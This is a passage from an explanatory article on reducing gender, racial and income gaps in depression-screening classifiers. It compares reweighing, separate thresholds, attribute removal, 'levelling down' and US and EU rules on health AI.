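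Before any fix, the true positive rate was 0.39 for men and 0.53 for women. The worst-group loss raised it to 0.73 for men and 0.82 for women, and the penalty raised it to 0.77 and 0.81. The false positive rate also rose. It went from 5% to 32% for men and from 8% to 35% for women under the worst-group loss, and to about 64% for both under the penalty. Precision after the fixes looks better than it should, because the figures are consistent with a test sample in which half the people were depressed, compared with about a quarter before the fixes.

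The same paper tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The prompt contained one, three or five example interviews, and some versions also listed signs of depression in language or told the model to treat people equally regardless of gender or race. With one example and a plain prompt, the TPR was 0.74 for men and 0.81 for women. With three examples, it was 0.73 for men and 0.71 for women, so the gap narrowed because the model missed more women.

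A prompt that combined an instruction to treat people equally with three examples achieved a perfect "equalized odds" score of 1.00. The true positive rate was 76% for both genders, but the false positive rate was about 38% for men and 22% for women. No prompt consistently reduced the differences between racial groups.

### Adding or removing group membership

Removing the sensitive attribute is the simplest method and usually the weakest, because other inputs reveal it. For example, a speech classifier that never receives a person's gender can still infer it from the pitch of their voice. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review, describes a study of American Medicaid patients in which reweighing reduced the difference between Black and White women's postpartum depression scores more than removing race did.

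Adding the demographic attribute as an input lets the classifier weigh the same signal differently in different groups. For example, staying at home might suggest depression in students but not in people with limited mobility. The classifier can also simply add a fixed amount to every score in the group with more depression, which may have happened when the phone-sensing audit added first-generation status to its weaker classifiers.

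Health researchers have not settled on whether a model should include the protected attribute. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review of 35 studies, includes several that added the attribute to the model and others that removed it. Adding the attribute requires collecting it from every patient, which raises privacy concerns for attributes such as sexual orientation or disability.

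### A separate threshold for each group

Changing thresholds doesn't require retraining the classifier, so it takes little work and is easy to inspect. Suppose a clinic screens 250 women and 250 men, with 50 depressed people in each group. At a threshold of 0.50, the classifier misses 12 of the depressed women and 20 of the depressed men. The clinic can close this gap in three ways.

| Thresholds | Women missed | Men missed | False alarms, women | False alarms, men | Accuracy |
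|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 for both | 12 (24%) | 20 (40%) | 30 (15%) | 20 (10%) | 83.6% |
| Men 0.40 | 12 (24%) | 12 (24%) | 30 (15%) | 44 (22%) | 80.4% |
| Women 0.55, men 0.45 | 16 (32%) | 16 (32%) | 21 (10.5%) | 30 (15%) | 83.4% |
| Women 0.60 | 20 (40%) | 20 (40%) | 14 (7%) | 20 (10%) | 85.2% |

Changing a group's threshold changes the result only for people whose scores lie between the old and new thresholds. Lowering the men's threshold to 0.40 flags 8 more depressed men and 24 more men without depression. The false positive rate, which was 5 points higher for women, becomes 7 points higher for men.

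The last option helps no one who is depressed and leaves 8 more depressed women undetected. It also has the highest accuracy, because most people aren't depressed and a higher threshold avoids false alarms, so software that searches for the most accurate classifier with equal FNRs would select it.

Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise the FNR or the FPR, but rarely both. To equalise both (equalized odds), the method of Hardt and colleagues may have to choose at random between two thresholds for some people. Two patients in the same group with the same score could then get different results by chance, which a doctor would struggle to explain.

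### Four populations and five methods

Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024) made the widest comparison of gap-reducing methods for depression, in *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*. They predicted depression from social, medical and lifestyle information in four datasets. Before any correction, the simpler of their two models missed depressed men more often than depressed women in three of the datasets.

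| Dataset | People | Prevalence | Balanced accuracy | How much higher the FNR was for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American children at risk of maltreatment, followed to age 18 | 911 | 40% | 0.62 | 41 points |
| French university students | 4,184 | 13% | 0.62 | Not significant |
| American national health survey | 36,259 | 9% | 0.72 | 17 points |
| UK Biobank, a study of British adults | 461,033 | 4% | 0.73 | 11 points |

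They then tried removing the attribute, reweighing, and adjusting the other inputs so that each had the same distribution in every group. They also tried two methods that act on the finished scores. One adjusts the scores to equalise FNRs. The other, their own, lowers the threshold for each group whose TPR is below the overall TPR until the two match. For example, if the TPR were 80% for women and 60% for men, and two-thirds of the depressed people were women, the overall TPR would be 73%. Men's TPR would rise to 73% and women's classifications would not change, leaving a 7-point gap.

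In the American survey, the TPR was 24.9 points higher for poorer people than for richer people, and reweighing cut this gap to 9.3 points. Dang and colleagues report that reweighing, adjusting the inputs and their own threshold method generally left balanced accuracy about the same, while adjusting the scores to equalise FNRs usually lowered it.

Dang and colleagues' own threshold method ranked first in 18 of 32 comparisons, reweighing in 12, and removing the demographic attribute in none. The ranking used a combined score that gives more weight to balanced accuracy than to the TPR gap, so a different weighting might change the order. By design, the threshold method produces more false positives. Dang and colleagues recommend it for primary care, where they think a false negative is worse, and prefer reweighing for specialist clinics.

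In the study's smallest dataset, every method for reducing the gap by sex significantly lowered balanced accuracy. Improving fairness on one attribute also often worsened it on another.

Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments*, tested classifiers that used video interviews with 73 people. The main label was any mental health condition, current or within the past year, so the study is only partly about depression. The researchers used the method of Hardt and colleagues to set separate thresholds for demographic groups, equalising false positive and false negative rates by gender, race, education and age in turn. The equalized odds ratio rose significantly for all four, even when the thresholds targeted only one. The paper shows the size of the improvement only in a chart. The average F1 fell by 0.06.

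Only 22 of the 73 people had no condition, so the false positive rate for any racial group depends on a few people. Jiang and colleagues left out groups with fewer than five people, which excluded all the Hispanic and non-binary participants from the relevant comparisons. A threshold set on so few people may not work well for new patients.

### What later studies add

Later work also found that gaps can shrink, but reported worse side effects. *Detecting cognitive impairment and psychological well-being among older adults* estimated negative affect (unpleasant moods) from recordings. Its best model had an equalized odds ratio of 0.19 or less on every attribute. Mitigation raised this to about 0.35, so one group's true positive rate or false positive rate was still about a third of another's.

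*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) applied three methods to models that predict which patients will stop treatment for opioid addiction: reweighing, a fairness constraint during training, and separate thresholds for each group. The separate thresholds reduced the gap in false positive rate between racial groups in three types of model but widened it to 14.9 points in a neural network. When the thresholds narrowed a gap, they often did so by raising error rates for every group compared.

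*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on 44 prediction tasks involving income, credit, reoffending, bank deposits and health care needs. The methods mostly improved results for one group by worsening them for another. Depending on the method, the true positive rate rose by a large amount for the worse-off group in 22% to 88% of tasks and fell by a large amount for the better-off group in 25% to 63%. Earlier studies of images and text had found losses for the better-served groups and no gain for the others.

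Chen and colleagues then applied the best method only to the worse-off group, leaving everyone else's predictions unchanged. That group kept its gains, the others lost nothing, and accuracy stayed about the same. The share of people given a positive result rose by only 0.01 on average. The approach resembles the threshold method of Dang and colleagues, and it is a good one to try first because two teams reached similar methods independently. In depression screening, it would add false positives, all of them in the group the change is meant to help.

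### Collecting more data

Better data is the only method here that can lower both error rates in one group without raising either in another. Dang and colleagues found a significant gap by sex in three datasets, and the gap was smallest in the largest dataset. They suggest that a bigger sample and more risk factors make a model depend less on sex. But the datasets also differ in age, prevalence and label, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

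Adding more of the same data may not reduce a gap. Training only on Black Facebook users did not improve predictions for them, which suggests that the posts contained too little information about depression. A developer can check this before collecting more data by training on a quarter, a half and then all of a group's existing data. If the group's error rates are still falling, data from more people should help. If they have levelled off, the developer probably needs a different kind of data for that group, such as interviews instead of public posts.

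### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use "levelling down" to mean closing a gap by making a better-served group worse off without helping the others. The women's threshold of 0.60 is an example. They trace the problem to how developers choose models. A fairness criterion such as equal opportunity requires TPRs to match but doesn't specify their level, so developers choose the level that gives the best accuracy. Changing the results of people near the threshold reduces accuracy the least, so the method raises some of these results in one group and lowers some in the other.

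They ran the introductory examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found this pattern in both. Reports usually give only the size of the gap, which hides the losses.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object to closing a gap by missing more cases in the better-served group, mainly because a missed illness harms the patient whatever happens to anyone else. Overlooking more depressed women, for example, makes nobody better off. A strict egalitarian, who thinks equality is good in itself, could still accept this way of closing the gap. Mittelstadt and colleagues also consider two more practical defences. One is that a group's advantage may be unjustified and may block others, as when a university spends most of its sports budget on men's teams. The other is that developers could deliberately degrade a model in protest, so that nobody can sell it until it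 works for everyone.

Neither defence fits a depression screen well. Detecting depression in women does not reduce the ability to detect it in men, and withholding a bad product is a simpler way to protest against it than making it worse and releasing it. Limited capacity is a better argument. If a clinic can follow up only 100 flags a week, flagging more men means flagging fewer women. This trade-off between patients can be fair, and it is not levelling down in the strict sense because the men benefit. When a flag is a penalty, such as when an employer receives the results, a higher threshold for the group with more false alarms protects its members.

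Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates as an alternative. The developer sets a floor, such as a TPR of at least 75% in every group, and improves the classifier for any group that falls below it. A weak classifier also needs a limit on false positives. The penalty-trained classifier above would meet a 75% floor for every racial group while wrongly flagging five in six people without depression. A tool that cannot meet both limits for a group should not be considered ready for that group, however small the gap between groups.

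### What the rules say

Courts have sometimes allowed levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools when ordered to desegregate them, which the US Supreme Court allowed in 1971. They consider such remedies fairly easy to justify under US equality law, because it focuses on equal treatment, and harder to justify under European Union law. Neither body of law was written for classifiers, and newer rules address them more directly. The rules described below date from 2024 and 2025, so a developer needs to check for later amendments.

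Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in US health programmes that receive federal money. The health department's 2024 rule extends the ban to tools that support decisions about patient care. The rule requires clinics to make reasonable efforts, by May 2025, to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

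The rule does not forbid those inputs or separate thresholds outright, and it does not limit gaps in FNR or FPR. The search might miss a speech classifier that infers sex from pitch without receiving it as an input, although the general ban would still apply. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 is stricter for employers, prohibiting different cutoff scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin on employment-related tests.

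The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses disease as a medical device. Its January 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI recommends that makers report performance separately by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. FDA guidance is not binding, and the draft does not specify an acceptable gap.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, which will usually include a depression classifier sold as a medical device. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. Where appropriate, the instructions must state how well the system performs for the specific groups it is meant for. The Act does not specify whether developers may use sex or race as an input or to set a decision threshold, so that question falls to discrimination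 and data protection law.

The EU AI Act removes one obstacle to auditing. European law normally restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health or sexual orientation, but the Act lets developers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest.
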